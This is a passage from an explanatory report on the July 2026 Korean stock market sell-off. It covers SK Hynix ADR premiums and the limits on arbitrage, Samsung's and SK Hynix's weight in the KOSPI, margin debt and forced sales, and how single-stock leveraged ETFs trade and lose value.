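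The table covers both securities from Friday 10 July, the ADRs' first day of trading. Each row is in chronological order, since Seoul closes before New York opens on the same date. The premium is how much more ten ADRs cost than one Seoul share at the New York close. Figures marked "about" are calculated from reported prices and percentage changes.

| Date | Seoul share (won) | ADR in New York | Premium |
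|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | 2,180,000 | $168.01 (+12.8% on the offer price) | 15.9% |
| 13 July | 1,845,000 (−15.4%) | about $152 (−9%) | about 24% |
| 14 July | about 1,913,000 (+4%) | $193.92 (+27.3%) | 51% |
| 15 July | about 2,082,000 (+9%) | about $176 (−9%) | about 26% |
| 16 July | 1,842,000 (−11.5%) | – | – |
| 27 July | about 1,816,000 | $143.02 | 16% |
| 28 July | 1,550,000 (−14.7%) | $130.17 (−9.0%) | 21% |
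| 29 July | 1,401,000 (−9.6%) | – | – |

The ADR gave investors in Seoul an overnight price for SK Hynix itself, where before they had to guess from Micron's and Nvidia's share prices. But it was a noisy guide to how the Seoul shares would move. They rose only about 9% after the ADR jumped 27% on 14 July. They also rose after the ADR fell on 13 July, presumably because New York was catching up with an earlier fall in Seoul.

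Some investors sold the Seoul shares and bought the ADRs. Shortly before the listing, the Swiss bank UBS recommended buying the ADRs and shorting the Seoul shares, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. The pair profits when the premium widens, even if SK Hynix loses value. Someone who bought ten ADRs at the offer price and shorted one Seoul share at 2,186,000 won would have been about $630 ahead by 14 July. By 27 July the ten ADRs were worth $60 less than their offer price, but the short sale had gained about 370,000 won, or $250, so the pair was still about $190 ahead before borrowing costs.

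Financial News (2026) lists this pair trade among the causes of the fall on 13 July, along with profit-taking and a nervous market. It probably explains little of the fall. Samsung, which had no new American listing, lost 10.70% that day. SK Hynix lost 4.7 percentage points more than Samsung, but the gap had been larger, at 5.5 points, on 2 July, before there were any ADRs to switch into. The earnings warning from Korea Investment & Securities on 13 July, which applied only to SK Hynix, may also explain part of that day's gap. The pair trade may have mattered more on other days.

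### Why arbitrage did not close the gap

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is dear. To compare the two securities, a trader converts the ADR price into won:

premium = (10 × ADR price in dollars × won per dollar) ÷ Seoul share price − 1

At the close on 10 July, ten SK Hynix ADRs cost $1,680.10. In *SK Hynix 50% Pricier in the US* (2026), Noh Young-hyun calculates that this was 2.527 million won at about 1,504 won to the dollar, 15.9% more than the Seoul price of 2.18 million won.

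If conversion were unrestricted, a trader could buy a Seoul share, deposit it with the custodian, receive ten ADRs and sell them in New York. These trades would raise the Seoul price and lower the American price, shrinking the premium until it barely covered the costs. Kim Kyung-eun's *ADR Arbitrage Calculations Have Changed* (2026) gives the value of ten ADRs on 28 July as about 1.88 million won and that of a Seoul share as 1.55 million. At those prices, the trader would have made about 330,000 won a share before costs.

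Traders could not convert shares or ADRs until 30 July, the day after the new shares were due to list in Seoul. Even then, SK Hynix expected converting a Seoul share into ADRs to take several weeks or more. An 18% fall in the ADR during the wait would wipe out the whole profit available on 28 July, and the ADR fell 9% that day alone. A trader who counts profits in won would also lose about 19,000 won a share for each 1% rise in the won. Shorting the ADR at the start and selling the dollars forward would remove most of both risks, but would cost money.

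The biggest obstacle was the limit on the number of ADRs. SK Hynix's first sale used the entire limit of 17.79 million shares' worth. Rhee Yunsu, the head of the Korea Securities Depository, said that investors could convert Seoul shares into ADRs only if existing ADR holders first turned theirs back into shares, according to Zhao Ying's *Conversion Quota Exhausted* (2026). ADR holders had no reason to do that, because on 28 July they would have swapped 1.88 million won of ADRs for a share worth 1.55 million won.

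Conversion limits how far the ADR price can fall below the Seoul share price, but not how far it can rise above it. If ten ADRs became cheaper than one Seoul share, traders could buy them, convert them without limit and sell the shares in Seoul. When the ADRs are more expensive, traders would need to convert shares into ADRs, but the depositary cannot go beyond the initial amount without the company's consent, as SK Hynix warned investors before the sale (*Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1*, 2026). On its July earnings call, the company said it had not decided whether to raise the limit (Song and Choi, 2026, *ADRs Can Be Converted to Won Shares Starting July 30*).

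Kim Soo-hyun of DS Investment & Securities had argued that the premium couldn't widen indefinitely because global investors could buy the cheaper Seoul shares. Lee's *SK hynix ADRs to follow Seoul-listed shares as premium narrows* (2026) reported this view on 14 July, hours before the ADR jumped 27%. The premium later fell, but Noh puts it back at 45.4% on 14 October, and Edaily's *SK Hynix ADR 49% Pricier in the US* (2026) puts it at 49% in November. Without conversion, nothing forces the gap to close, so buying the cheaper shares is a bet that it will. Zhao Ying cites Bloomberg data showing that TSMC's ADRs, which have a similar one-way structure, have traded at an average premium of 12.6% over five years.

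Premium figures from July often compare prices from different times. Money Today's 35% for 28 July compares the ADR's close on the 27th with the Seoul close on the 28th, before New York could react. About twelve hours later, the ADR had fallen 9% and the premium was 21%. The 51% figure for 14 July uses a Seoul close from before Seoul could react to New York. Measured against the next Seoul close, the premium was about 39%.

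### Days when Seoul fell first

On 23 June, after the KOSPI had lost 10%, the selling in New York was heavier than the day before. Goldman and Towfighi report that the Nasdaq closed down 2.21%, Nvidia fell about 4% and Micron fell 13%. Micron's fall was very close to those of Samsung and SK Hynix, although the company had released no bad news and was due to publish its results the next day.

Seoul again fell before New York on 28 July. The KOSPI lost 10.84%, and the Philadelphia index then dropped as much as 6% before closing down 4.49%. Roytburg describes Korea's volatile retail market as infecting Western markets.

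The evidence that Seoul's fall spread to New York is stronger for June than for July. The Philadelphia index was already falling before Seoul's crash on 28 July, and that day was its fourth losing session in a row. Investors in both cities were also reacting to the same reports about CXMT and Chinese lithography. When a report appears at breakfast time in Seoul, Korean shares fall first and American shares fall about fourteen hours later, even if no American investor looks at the KOSPI, so the order of the falls doesn't show that one caused the other. There was no such report on 23 June, which makes it more likely that the fall in Seoul itself frightened American investors. But many investors were also worried about AI spending, and Seoul may have fallen first only because it was the first large chip market to open.

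Chip stocks in New York did not follow every Asian market. On 16 July the KOSPI fell 6.4%, while TSMC's shares rose 1.2% in Taiwan. Micron then lost 5.6% in New York, and TSMC's American depositary receipts fell 2.3% despite the gain in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world* (2026).

### Measuring the spread

The simplest measure compares each night's American return with Seoul's opening gap, the percentage change from the previous close to the opening price. If the two usually have the same sign and large moves go together, their correlation is close to 1. A regression also estimates how large a gap goes with a given American return. It might show, for example, that a 1% fall in the Philadelphia index goes with a 0.8% lower opening in Seoul. Each New York session has to be paired with the Seoul opening that follows it, so Tuesday's session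 in New York goes with Wednesday's opening in Seoul.

A high correlation could result from contagion, where one market falls because the other did, or from both markets reacting to the same news. If Alphabet cuts its budget, Micron falls overnight and SK Hynix opens lower in the morning. The correlation is the same whether Korean investors reacted to Micron's price or to Alphabet's announcement.

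Correlation also rises in turbulent periods for an arithmetical reason. Suppose Seoul's gap always equals the American return plus local noise with a standard deviation of 1%. If American returns also have a standard deviation of 1%, the correlation is 0.71. If the standard deviation of American returns rises to 3%, the correlation is 0.95, although Seoul responds to them as before. A jump in correlation in July 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the link had become stronger.

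The economists Francis Diebold and Kamil Yilmaz devised a way to measure spillovers between markets separately in each direction. A researcher fits a model in which each market's return depends on the recent returns of all the markets, and uses it to forecast returns some days ahead. The method estimates what share of the variance of each market's forecast errors came from surprises, or shocks, in the other markets. If New York's shocks account for 40% of Seoul's error variance and Seoul's account for 10% of New York's, the spillover index for the pair is the average, 25%, and New York is the net sender of shocks.

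This method is more informative than a single correlation, but it doesn't solve the problem of news that affects both markets. When a shock hits both, the method has to divide it between them by a statistical rule. If Seoul opens first after a piece of global news, the model will tend to count the news as a Korean shock that spread to New York.

Woo's *The Loop-Gain Matrix* (2026) estimates a similar share of variance inside the Korean market. Leveraged ETFs have to trade near the close in the direction of the day's move, which can push the closing price too far. To test whether orders tied to SK Hynix also displaced Samsung's close, Woo checked whether Samsung's price tended to reverse overnight after a large move in SK Hynix. It did after single-stock leveraged ETFs launched on 27 May, and the effect was stronger than in nearly all of 182 comparison pairs of other large Korean shares. Woo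 attributes about 41% of the variance in Samsung's closing displacement to leveraged funds tied to SK Hynix. This share applies only to the temporary error in the closing price, which is much smaller than Samsung's overall volatility. The overnight window also includes the whole American session, and Woo warns that leaving out American news distorts the estimate.

In *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026), Yinhong Zhao, an economist at Princeton, measures how Korean shares respond over several days to American market moves from before the Seoul opening. This helps with the question of contagion because if a night's news really changes what SK Hynix is worth, the change in price should last. For Samsung and SK Hynix after 27 May, about 75% of the first-day response had reversed by the next close. Zhao found no such reversal in the same two shares before the launch, in other Korean shares after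 it, or in American shares with their own leveraged ETFs.

Common news alone can't explain the result, though it covers only two companies over about three months. American news may well have started many of the moves in Seoul, but most of the first day's response in the two largest shares came from trading in Korea. Zhao attributes this to speculators buying or selling ahead of the leveraged ETFs' closing orders.

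## How two companies moved the whole index

Trading in two shares could move the whole KOSPI because of how the Korea Exchange calculates it. The index adds up the market value of every company on the main market and compares the total with its value on 4 January 1980, which counts as 100. A company's weight is its percentage of the total. The index's return over a day is the sum of each company's weight at the previous close (w) times the change in its share price (r):

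index return = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

A company's contribution to the index's move is its weight multiplied by its percentage price change. If a company with a weight of 28% falls by 10%, it takes 2.8 percentage points off the index. The same fall in a company with a weight of 0.1% takes off 0.01 percentage points.

### The weights of Samsung and SK Hynix

On 22 June, the day of the record close, SK Hynix was worth 2,080 trillion won and Samsung 2,067 trillion (Jun, 2026, *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom*). Samsung had been the most valuable company in the index since November 2000.

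Each weight in the table is the company's share price multiplied by its number of shares, divided by the market's total value. The figures in Financial News' *If You Exclude Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, It's a Bear Market* (2026) add up to a total of about 7,397 trillion won on 19 June. Totals for other dates are estimated by assuming that the market's value moved in line with the KOSPI. For the afternoon of 29 July, the estimate is about 2% below the total in Seong Jin-woo's *SK Hynix Plunges 15%* (2026), so each weight could be about half a percentage point too high.

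| Date | Samsung | SK Hynix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about 20% | about 14% | about 34% |
| 22 June 2026 | 27.7% | 27.9% | 55.7% |
| 30 June 2026 | 28.2% | 27.5% | 55.7% |
| 31 July 2026 | 28.3% | 23.2% | 51.5% |

Samsung's weight hardly changed in July because its shares fell about as much as the index. SK Hynix's shares fell much further, and its weight dropped by more than four percentage points.

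Published figures for the two companies' combined weight vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Samsung's preferred shares, which trade separately, were worth about 184 trillion won on 22 June and add about 2.5 percentage points. They may explain why the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026) put the combined weight above 57% at the end of June. Lee Yeon-woo wrote on 13 July that the two companies made up more than 60% of the KOSPI, which is too high for that index but close to their weight in the narrower KOSPI 200. Their share of the KOSPI 200 rose from 39% at the start of the year to 52% in mid-May, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix Jump from 39% to 52%* (2026). Yeom Seung-jun of Meritz Securities (2026) later put it at 60.7%.

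The weights rose mainly because the two share prices rose. From the end of 2025 to 22 June, the KOSPI gained 116%, Samsung nearly 200% and SK Hynix more than 340%. Multiplying each company's gain by its starting weight shows that Samsung contributed about 40 percentage points of the index's rise and SK Hynix about 47, together three-quarters of the total. All the other companies together gained about 45%. Shinhan Investment & Securities found that the whole chip industry accounted for 79% of the increase in the KOSPI's market value in the first half of the year, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Has Jumped 87%* (2026).

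By June, share price gains at Samsung and SK Hynix were masking losses elsewhere in the index. The KOSPI rose 6.8% between 1 and 19 June while 78% of its shares fell. Financial News cites an estimate that without the two companies the index would have slipped from about 4,245 to about 4,110.

### How concentrated the KOSPI was

A common measure of an index's concentration is one divided by the sum of its squared weights. The result is the number of equally weighted shares that would make an index just as concentrated. The data company FnGuide put it at 5.75 for the KOSPI in early July, although the index contains more than 900 shares. The Economist put it at 13 in an August analysis summarised by the Electronic Times (2026). The lower number fits the weights better. With Samsung at 28.2% and SK Hynix at 27.5%, the measure can't exceed 6.5, however evenly the remaining weight is spread. The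 Economist also put the two companies' combined weight in June at just over 40%, and a smaller weight would produce a higher number.

The magazine's comparison with Switzerland is more useful. The five largest companies in the Swiss Performance Index make up nearly half of it, but they work in different industries, including drugs, food and finance, so bad news for one often doesn't affect the others. Samsung and SK Hynix, however, both depend on memory prices, so the same bad news can hurt both.

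Suppose two shares each make up 25% of an index and typically move by 4% a day. If they always move together, they typically move the index by 2%. If they move independently, their gains and losses partly cancel out, and the typical effect is about 1.4%. According to The Economist, the KOSPI was about four times as volatile from May to July as its average for the previous year, and it moved by 5% or more on about one trading day in three.

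Concentration also changes what a high volatility index means. The VKOSPI measures the volatility that option prices imply for the KOSPI 200 over the next 30 days, and it normally rises when shares fall. But in the first half of 2026 it rose with the market. Yeom attributes this to the growing weight of the two companies and argues that a high VKOSPI was therefore not simply a sign of fear.

### The fall of 28 July, step by step

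On the evening of 27 July, Samsung had a weight of about 26.9% and SK Hynix about 23.4%. The next day Samsung fell 13.39% and SK Hynix 14.65%, so their contributions were:

Samsung: 26.9% × −13.39% = −3.6 percentage points

SK Hynix: 23.4% × −14.65% = −3.4 percentage points

Together, the two companies accounted for 7.0 of the 10.84 percentage points that the index lost, or about 65%. The other companies, which made up 49.7% of the index, accounted for the remaining 3.8 points. Their average fall, weighted by market value, was therefore 3.8 ÷ 0.497, or about 7.7%. If the two companies had started at 52% of the index, the others' average fall would have been only slightly smaller, at about 7.4%.

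The two companies account for only part of the difference between Seoul and Tokyo. If Samsung and SK Hynix had closed unchanged and all other shares had fallen as they did, the KOSPI would have lost 3.8%, close to the 3.95% fall in Japan's Nikkei 225 that day. But the other Korean companies fell nearly twice as far on average as the Nikkei, which also contains many chip-related shares.

The selling reached most large Korean companies. Hyundai Motor fell 9.68%, the battery maker LG Energy Solution 5.71% and the bank KB Financial 4.29%, according to Edaily. Of the 14 largest companies, only Samsung Biologics rose, by 0.26%, as Financial News (2026) reported.

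The two chipmakers still caused some of these falls indirectly. Samsung Life Insurance, which fell 8.51%, and Samsung C&T, which fell 10.16%, both own large stakes in Samsung Electronics and lose value when its shares fall. SK Square owns about a fifth of SK Hynix. The formula counts a fall in any of these companies as part of the rest of the market, so it understates how much of the decline began with memory chips.

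Index arithmetic doesn't explain why Hyundai and KB Financial fell. When investors take money out of a fund that follows the index, the fund has to sell some of its shares in every company it holds, including carmakers and banks. An investor who has lost money on SK Hynix may also have to sell other shares to repay a loan. The arithmetic can't separate the effects of these sales from those of ordinary worry about the Korean economy.

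### Narrow falls, then broad ones

The next table applies the same calculation to the month's other main sessions and to July as a whole. Contributions are in percentage points.

| Date | KOSPI | Samsung's contribution | SK Hynix's contribution | Contribution of all others | Average change in all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | −7.89% | −2.5 | −3.9 | −1.5 | −3.3% |
| 13 July | −8.95% | −2.9 | −3.9 | −2.1 | −4.5% |
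| 16 July | −6.37% | −2.4 | −2.9 | −1.1 | −2.3% |
| 20 July | −4.46% | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.3 | −4.7% |
| 28 July | −10.84% | −3.6 | −3.4 | −3.8 | −7.7% |
| 29 July | −5.98% | −1.4 | −2.2 | −2.5 | −4.8% |
| 31 July | +17.91% | +7.1 | +6.3 | +4.6 | +8.6% |
| All of July | −22.19% | −6.0 | −9.8 | −6.3 | −14% |

On 13 July, Samsung and SK Hynix accounted for 6.8 of the 8.95 points lost, or 76%. SK Hynix fell slightly more than on 28 July, but the other companies fell much less, by about 4.5% on average.

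The two companies accounted for about 80% of the loss on 2 and 16 July. On 20 July they accounted for less than half, and the other companies fell further than either chipmaker. Investors were worried about oil supplies as well as AI that day. The two big falls at the end of the month were also broader than those in the first half.

The early losses were narrow. By 10 July, when the KOSPI was down more than 11% for the month, an index of its small companies had risen 0.79% and financial shares in the KOSPI 200 had gained 6.90% (Park, 2026, *KOSPI Down 11% Amid Semiconductor Plunge*). Investors seem to have moved money out of chips and into banks and entertainment companies. But all the companies other than Samsung and SK Hynix had together lost about 6%, so other big companies must have been falling too.

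Over the next three weeks, the rest of the market fell too. By 30 July, the KOSPI's mid-sized companies had lost all their first-half gains, according to Edaily's *Large Caps Plunge 35% This Month* (2026). The market outside the two chipmakers was by then down about 21% for July, but a rebound on the 31st reduced the loss to 14%.

The KOSPI and the Kosdaq together lost 921 trillion won of market value on 28 and 29 July, according to Moon Hye-jin's *KOSPI and KOSDAQ Fall Together* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix accounted for about 560 trillion won of that loss.

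The two companies made up 56% of the KOSPI's weight and accounted for 71% of its loss in July. Yeom's estimate is higher, at 80%, but it covers the whole chip industry from 22 June to 27 July. The two companies alone accounted for about 71% of the loss in that period too, so Samsung's preferred shares and smaller chip companies probably make up most of the difference.

### The Kosdaq and the typical share

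An equal-weighted index counts a tiny company as much as Samsung, so its return is the simple average of all the share price changes. Such an index would show how the typical Korean share did in July. A count of rising and falling shares gives a cruder measure. Kim Hyo-jin's *Helpless in July's Plunge* (2026) reports that 566 of 917 KOSPI shares, or 62%, fell during the month. On the Kosdaq, 75% fell.

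On some of the worst days, the Kosdaq, where neither chipmaker is listed, fell almost exactly as much as the KOSPI excluding the two chipmakers. The Kosdaq lost 4.55% on 13 July and 7.72% on 28 July, compared with about 4.5% and 7.7% for the rest of the KOSPI. Over the month it lost 21.4%, nearly as much as the full KOSPI and well over the 14% lost by the KOSPI without the chipmakers.

This is good evidence that concentration can't explain the whole Korean sell-off. An investor who owned no Samsung or SK Hynix could still have lost more than a fifth of their money in a month. But some of the Kosdaq's losses had other causes. Kolon TissueGene, a biotechnology company listed there, fell 86% after a disappointing clinical trial.

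Kosdaq investors also had smaller gains to offset their losses, because the Kosdaq had fallen in the first half of the year while the KOSPI had doubled. By the end of June, the Kosdaq was back at its late-January level and the KOSPI without its seven leading shares was back at its early-February level, according to Edaily. Samsung and SK Hynix shareholders who had bought at the start of the year were still well ahead after July, but investors in the typical smaller company had missed most of the rally and then shared in the fall.

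### What a cap would have changed

Index providers can limit concentration by capping the weight of a single share. On a review date, the provider multiplies an oversized company's market value by a factor below one so that its weight equals the cap. The other companies' weights rise in proportion. The factor usually stays fixed until the next review, so a share that rises faster than the others can exceed the cap in the meantime.

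For example, a 20% cap on the KOSPI at the end of June would have counted about 52% of Samsung's market value and 54% of SK Hynix's. The other companies would have made up 60% of the index instead of 44%. Over July, the capped index would have returned:

0.20 × −21.40% + 0.20 × −35.72% + 0.60 × −14.3% = −20.0%

The table gives the result for other caps, assuming the provider set the weights on 30 June and did not change them during the month.

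| Cap on each of the two companies | Return in July |
|---|---|
| No cap | −22.2% |
| 25% | −21.4% |
| 20% | −20.0% |
| 10% | −17.2% |
| Both companies excluded | −14.3% |

Caps of 20 or 25% would have made little difference. Even a 10% cap would have left a loss of about 9% on 28 July, because the other companies were falling heavily. It would have helped more on 13 July, reducing the index's loss from 8.95% to about 6%.

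These calculations hold every share's price change fixed. But funds that followed a capped index would have owned less of Samsung and SK Hynix and more of everything else, so the chip shares might have risen less before July and fallen less during it. The size of this effect depends on how much money is in such funds, since a cap doesn't stop households from buying SK Hynix directly.

Some limits apply to the funds themselves. A fund that wants the usual American tax treatment generally can't keep more than a quarter of its assets in one company. European rules let many index funds hold up to 20% in each company, and up to 35% in one of them in exceptional market conditions. India's market regulator sets its own limits for the indexes that funds there may follow.

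A cap also reduces investors' returns when the largest companies' shares are rising fastest. If Samsung and SK Hynix had each been capped at 10% of the KOSPI at the end of 2025, with no later adjustments, the index would have gained about 90% by 22 June instead of 116%. Regular reviews would probably have reduced the gain further, because index funds would have had to sell shares in the two companies each time and buy shares that were lagging.

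## Borrowed money and leveraged funds

Korean investors used borrowed money to buy chip shares mainly by taking loans from their brokers or by buying leveraged ETFs, which take on the extra exposure inside the fund. Both lead to selling after a price fall, whatever the investor thinks the shares are worth. A broker sells only when an account runs short of money, usually at the opening, while a leveraged fund trades near the close every day.

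### From purchase to forced sale

The riskiest kind of broker credit lasts only a few days. A buyer in Seoul needs only about 30 to 40% of the price up front and has until the second trading day after the purchase to pay the rest. If the buyer misses that deadline, the broker sells the shares in the next morning's opening auction, as Jun Ji-hye (2026) explains in *KOSPI rout pushes forced stock sales to highest level*.

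Suppose an investor bought one SK Hynix share at the close on Tuesday 28 July for 1.55 million won, putting down 40%, or 620,000 won, and owing the broker the other 930,000 by Thursday. By Thursday's close the share had fallen 15%, to about 1.32 million won. If the investor couldn't pay, the broker would sell the share on Friday morning. A sale at Thursday's closing price would leave the investor with about 392,000 won after repaying the broker, a loss of 37% of the money put down. SK Hynix closed on Friday at 1,718,000 won, and a sale at that price would have made the investor a profit.

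Brokers made 122 billion won of forced sales on the Friday of the KOSPI's record gain, according to industry figures in Kwon's *The Stock Market Is Scary* (2026).

An ordinary margin loan lasts longer, at interest of around 9% a year, and the broker monitors the value of the shares rather than a payment date. The shares usually have to be worth at least 140% of the loan. An investor who buys 10 million won of shares with 4 million won of savings and a 6 million won loan starts at 167%. The ratio drops to 140% if the shares fall 16%, and to 133% if they fall 20%. At 133%, the broker asks the investor to repay about 290,000 won or provide more security, and sells shares if the investor does neither.

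Many accounts reach this point together because their owners borrowed to buy the same shares at similar prices. Noh Dong-gil of Shinhan Securities estimated in June that investors had done much of their recent borrowing when the KOSPI was between 8,200 and 8,400. In Noh's experience, investors often start selling voluntarily when their losses approach 15%, and the risk of forced sales rises sharply at about 20%. A 20% fall from those levels would put the KOSPI between 6,560 and 6,720, and it closed below that range on 20 July. Investors who had borrowed to buy SK Hynix reached a 20% loss sooner, because its shares fell 28% between 1 and 13 July.

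In mid-June, Samsung and SK Hynix accounted for 9.1 trillion of the 37.8 trillion won in margin loans, according to Korea Economic Daily. Each forced sale can lower the price a little and push the next account below its limit.

### How much investors owed

Published figures for the debt over the same few weeks range from about 29 trillion to 62 trillion won, mostly because they include different loans.

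| What the figure counts | Date (2026) | Trillion won |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loans and unpaid purchases | End of May | 39.4 |
| Margin loans, KOSPI and Kosdaq | 24 June (record) | 38.6 |
| Margin loans and loans against shares already owned | Second-quarter average | 61.9 |
| "Leveraged positions" | Early July | 29.2 |
| Margin loans, KOSPI and Kosdaq | 3 August | 27.4 |

The first figure comes from the Bank of Korea. According to Kim Byeo-ri's *Margin financing balance reaches 39.4 trillion won, up fivefold in a year* (2026), it had risen 11.2 trillion won since the start of the year, the largest rise since the series began in 1999. The 61.9 trillion won figure comes from Financial News' *The Aftermath of 62 Trillion Won in Margin Investing* (2026).

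The Indian magazine Outlook Business reports a record 29.2 trillion won (about $19.7 billion) in "leveraged positions" without defining the term. The figure most likely counts only margin loans on the KOSPI. Kosdaq margin loans had fallen by more than 2 trillion won in just over a month, to below 7 trillion by 24 July, according to Financial News' *KOSDAQ 'margin debt' falls below the 7 trillion won mark as well* (2026), so they must have been about 9 trillion in June. Subtracting that from the record total of 38.6 trillion leaves between 29 and 30 trillion for the KOSPI. If this reading is right, the 29.2 trillion figure excludes Kosdaq loans, loans against shares that investors already owned, and all the leverage inside ETFs.

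These figures exclude bank loans that people spent on shares. Lee and Cha interviewed Lee Jung-min, a 40-year-old who borrowed 50 million won against an apartment to trade. Household bank loans rose by 7.6 trillion won in June, the most in 22 months, and the Bank of Korea named share buying as one of the main reasons.

Margin loans were small compared with the market, at about 0.5% of the value of all Korean shares, and the Bank of Korea judged in early June that leveraged investing was not excessive on that measure. But the loans grew by 72.5% in 2025, about twice as fast as in the United States or China, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Korea Margin Debt Hits Record as Samsung, SK Hynix Spur Retail Leverage*. Margin loans on chip shares rose from about 2 trillion won at the end of 2025 to nearly 8 trillion in April.

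### Forced sales in June and July

Brokers' reported forced sales rose from 264 billion won in April to 708 billion in May and 1.12 trillion in June, and were 993 billion in July. The largest daily totals were similar in June and July. Forced sales reached 166.2 billion won on 5 June, 169.8 billion on another day within the following week, and 142.2 billion on 9 July.

These numbers appear to cover only the short-term credit in the SK Hynix example. Jun gives the 166.2 billion won of 5 June as 9.1% of the balance it came from, so that balance was about 1.8 trillion won. Margin loans were about twenty times as large. The July dates also fit short-term credit. Shares bought on Monday 6 July needed full payment by Wednesday, the KOSPI fell 4.9% on Tuesday, and forced sales jumped on Thursday to about five times the previous day's amount. A day's forced sales therefore mostly result from falls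 on earlier days, so they can deepen a sell-off but can't start one.

They were also small, totaling less in all of July than a tenth of an average day's trading in SK Hynix shares. But Zhao finds that the opening auction handles only about a third as much trading as the closing auction, so even a modest sell order there can lower the first price of the day.

The fall in outstanding margin loans suggests much heavier selling. They fell by 11.2 trillion won between 24 June and 3 August, including more than 3 trillion on 31 July. Borrowers who sell shares repay their loans when the sale settles, two trading days later, so the selling behind the 31 July drop probably took place largely on 29 July. Foreign investors sold much less that day than the day before, so selling by borrowers may have mattered more. Some borrowers will have repaid in cash, though, and the loan figures don't separate forced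 sales from voluntary ones.

Yang Chen's *Korean Stocks Plunge* reports that by 13 July brokers had completely liquidated between 320,000 and 360,000 accounts. This count is uncertain because the forced sales reported for July up to then totalled 344 billion won, only about 1 million won per account. Sales under ordinary margin loans would add to that total, but the article gives no breakdown.

By early August, brokerage analysts thought much of the selling of leveraged positions was over, according to Herald Business' *Can't Trust Even a 17% KOSPI Jump* (2026). Edaily reported on 1 September that margin loans grew by about 6 trillion won during August, although share trading had slowed to its lowest rate of the year.

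### The trade a leveraged fund must make

The Korea Exchange listed sixteen single-stock leveraged products on 27 May 2026. Fourteen aim for twice the daily return of Samsung or SK Hynix, and two inverse funds aim for twice the daily return in the opposite direction. Similar products had been trading in Hong Kong since 2025. Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (2026), says in *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* that it approved domestic versions to give Korean investors better protection than they had abroad.

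A fund with assets A and leverage L starts the day with exposure of L × A to the share. If the share returns r, that exposure becomes L × A × (1 + r). The fund's assets become A × (1 + L × r), because its gain or loss is L times the share's. To offer the same leverage the next day, the fund needs exposure of L times its new assets. The trade at the close is the difference between the exposure it needs and the exposure it has:

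L × A × (1 + L × r) − L × A × (1 + r) = L(L − 1) × r × A

On 28 July SK Hynix fell 14.65%. A double-leveraged fund that began the day with assets of 100 had exposure of 200. The fall reduced its exposure to 170.7 and its assets to 70.7. To return to double leverage, the fund had to cut its exposure to 141.4 by selling 29.3. The formula gives the same answer: 2 × 1 × −14.65% × 100 = −29.3.

For an inverse fund, L is −2 and L(L − 1) is 6, so it has to trade three times as much as an ordinary double-leveraged fund of the same size. When the share falls, the inverse fund's assets grow and it needs a larger bet against the share, so it adds to the ordinary funds' selling instead of offsetting it. Inverse funds mattered less in practice because investors had put only about 300 billion won into them by 19 June, compared with 8.2 trillion in the other funds.

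The domestic funds' assets grew from 4.3 trillion won to 14 trillion within three weeks. They peaked at 17.6 trillion and had fallen to 9.92 trillion by late July, according to *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (2026). The largest fund was CSOP's SK Hynix product in Hong Kong, which reached $17 billion and was briefly the world's biggest single-stock leveraged ETF, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Edaily. Many funds abroad get their exposure from a bank through a swap, a contract that pays the share's return. The bank buys or sells the shares to hedge the swap, so the trade still reaches the Seoul market near the close.

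Zhao gives the example of 5 June, when SK Hynix fell 9.9%. Leveraged products tied to the share had assets of 21.5 trillion won worldwide, nearly twice the value of its shares traded on an average day. They had to sell 4.3 trillion won, or 36% of an average day's trading, close to an auction that normally handles about a tenth of the day's trading. After the launch, the required trade averaged 22.4% of the day's trading in SK Hynix and peaked at 50.4%.

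### Why holders lost more than twice the share's loss

A fund that doubles each day's return doesn't double the return over a longer period. If a share falls by 10% one day and rises by 10% the next, it goes from 100 to 90 to 99 and ends 1% lower. A double-leveraged fund falls by 20% and then rises by 20%, ending 4% lower.

| | Share price | Fund's assets | Exposure before the trade | Exposure after the trade |
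|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | – | 200 |
| After a 10% fall | 90 | 80 | 180 | 160 |
| After a 10% rise | 99 | 96 | 176 | 192 |

The trade after the first day causes the extra loss. The fund sold 20 of exposure at the lower price, so the 10% rise earned it 16. If it had kept the full 180, it would have earned 18 and ended at 98, a loss exactly twice the share's. After the rise, the fund bought back 16 of exposure at the higher price. An inverse fund would also end at 96, after gaining 20% and then losing 20%.

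The damage grows with the size of the swings. If the share fell 2% and then rose 2%, the fund would lose only 0.16%. In a steady trend the effect can help, since two 10% rises in the share lift it by 21% and the fund by 44%. But SK Hynix rarely moved steadily in the summer of 2026.

By mid-July, SK Hynix was 10.2% below its price when the funds launched. The double-leveraged funds had lost 30 to 40%, and the inverse fund, which bet against the share, had lost more than 40%, according to Financial News' *Average Daily Turnover Reaches 130%* (2026). Yoon's *Leveraged ETFs Surge and Plunge* (2026) reports that the largest Korean fund on SK Hynix closed at 7,430 won on 29 October, 63% below its listing price of 20,000. The share itself was down by about a quarter.

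### Who bought, and what they lost

According to Lee and Cha, individuals bought about 78 trillion won ($54.2 billion) of KOSPI shares in May and June. That was most of the 99 trillion won they bought in the first half. Their net purchases dropped to 5 trillion won in July.

Zhao estimates that households owned about 92% of the Korean leveraged funds. Some of the money came from less risky products. Korean investors put an average of 172 billion won a day into domestic chip ETFs before the leveraged funds launched, and took out 287 billion won a day in the first week afterwards. These flow figures come from a study by Jang Geun-hyuk of the Korea Capital Market Institute, which Park Sun-yeop (2026) summarises in *Retail Investors Pour 8 Trillion Won into Semiconductor 2x ETFs*.

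Many people bought after the funds had risen. According to Digital Today, 6,430 clients of Korea Investment & Securities owned the largest Samsung fund on 8 June, having paid an average price of 26,327 won. Their average loss was 23%, although the fund still traded slightly above its listing price. Financial News' *Picking Up a Falling Knife* (2026) reports that investors put a net 7.34 trillion won into the sixteen products between 16 June and 15 July, as prices fell. *Asset manager's rare warning reaffirms risks of single-stock leveraged ETFs* (Park Han-sol, 21 July 2026) reports that Bae Jae-kyu, the head of Korea Investment Management, was urging investors to "pull out of" such funds.

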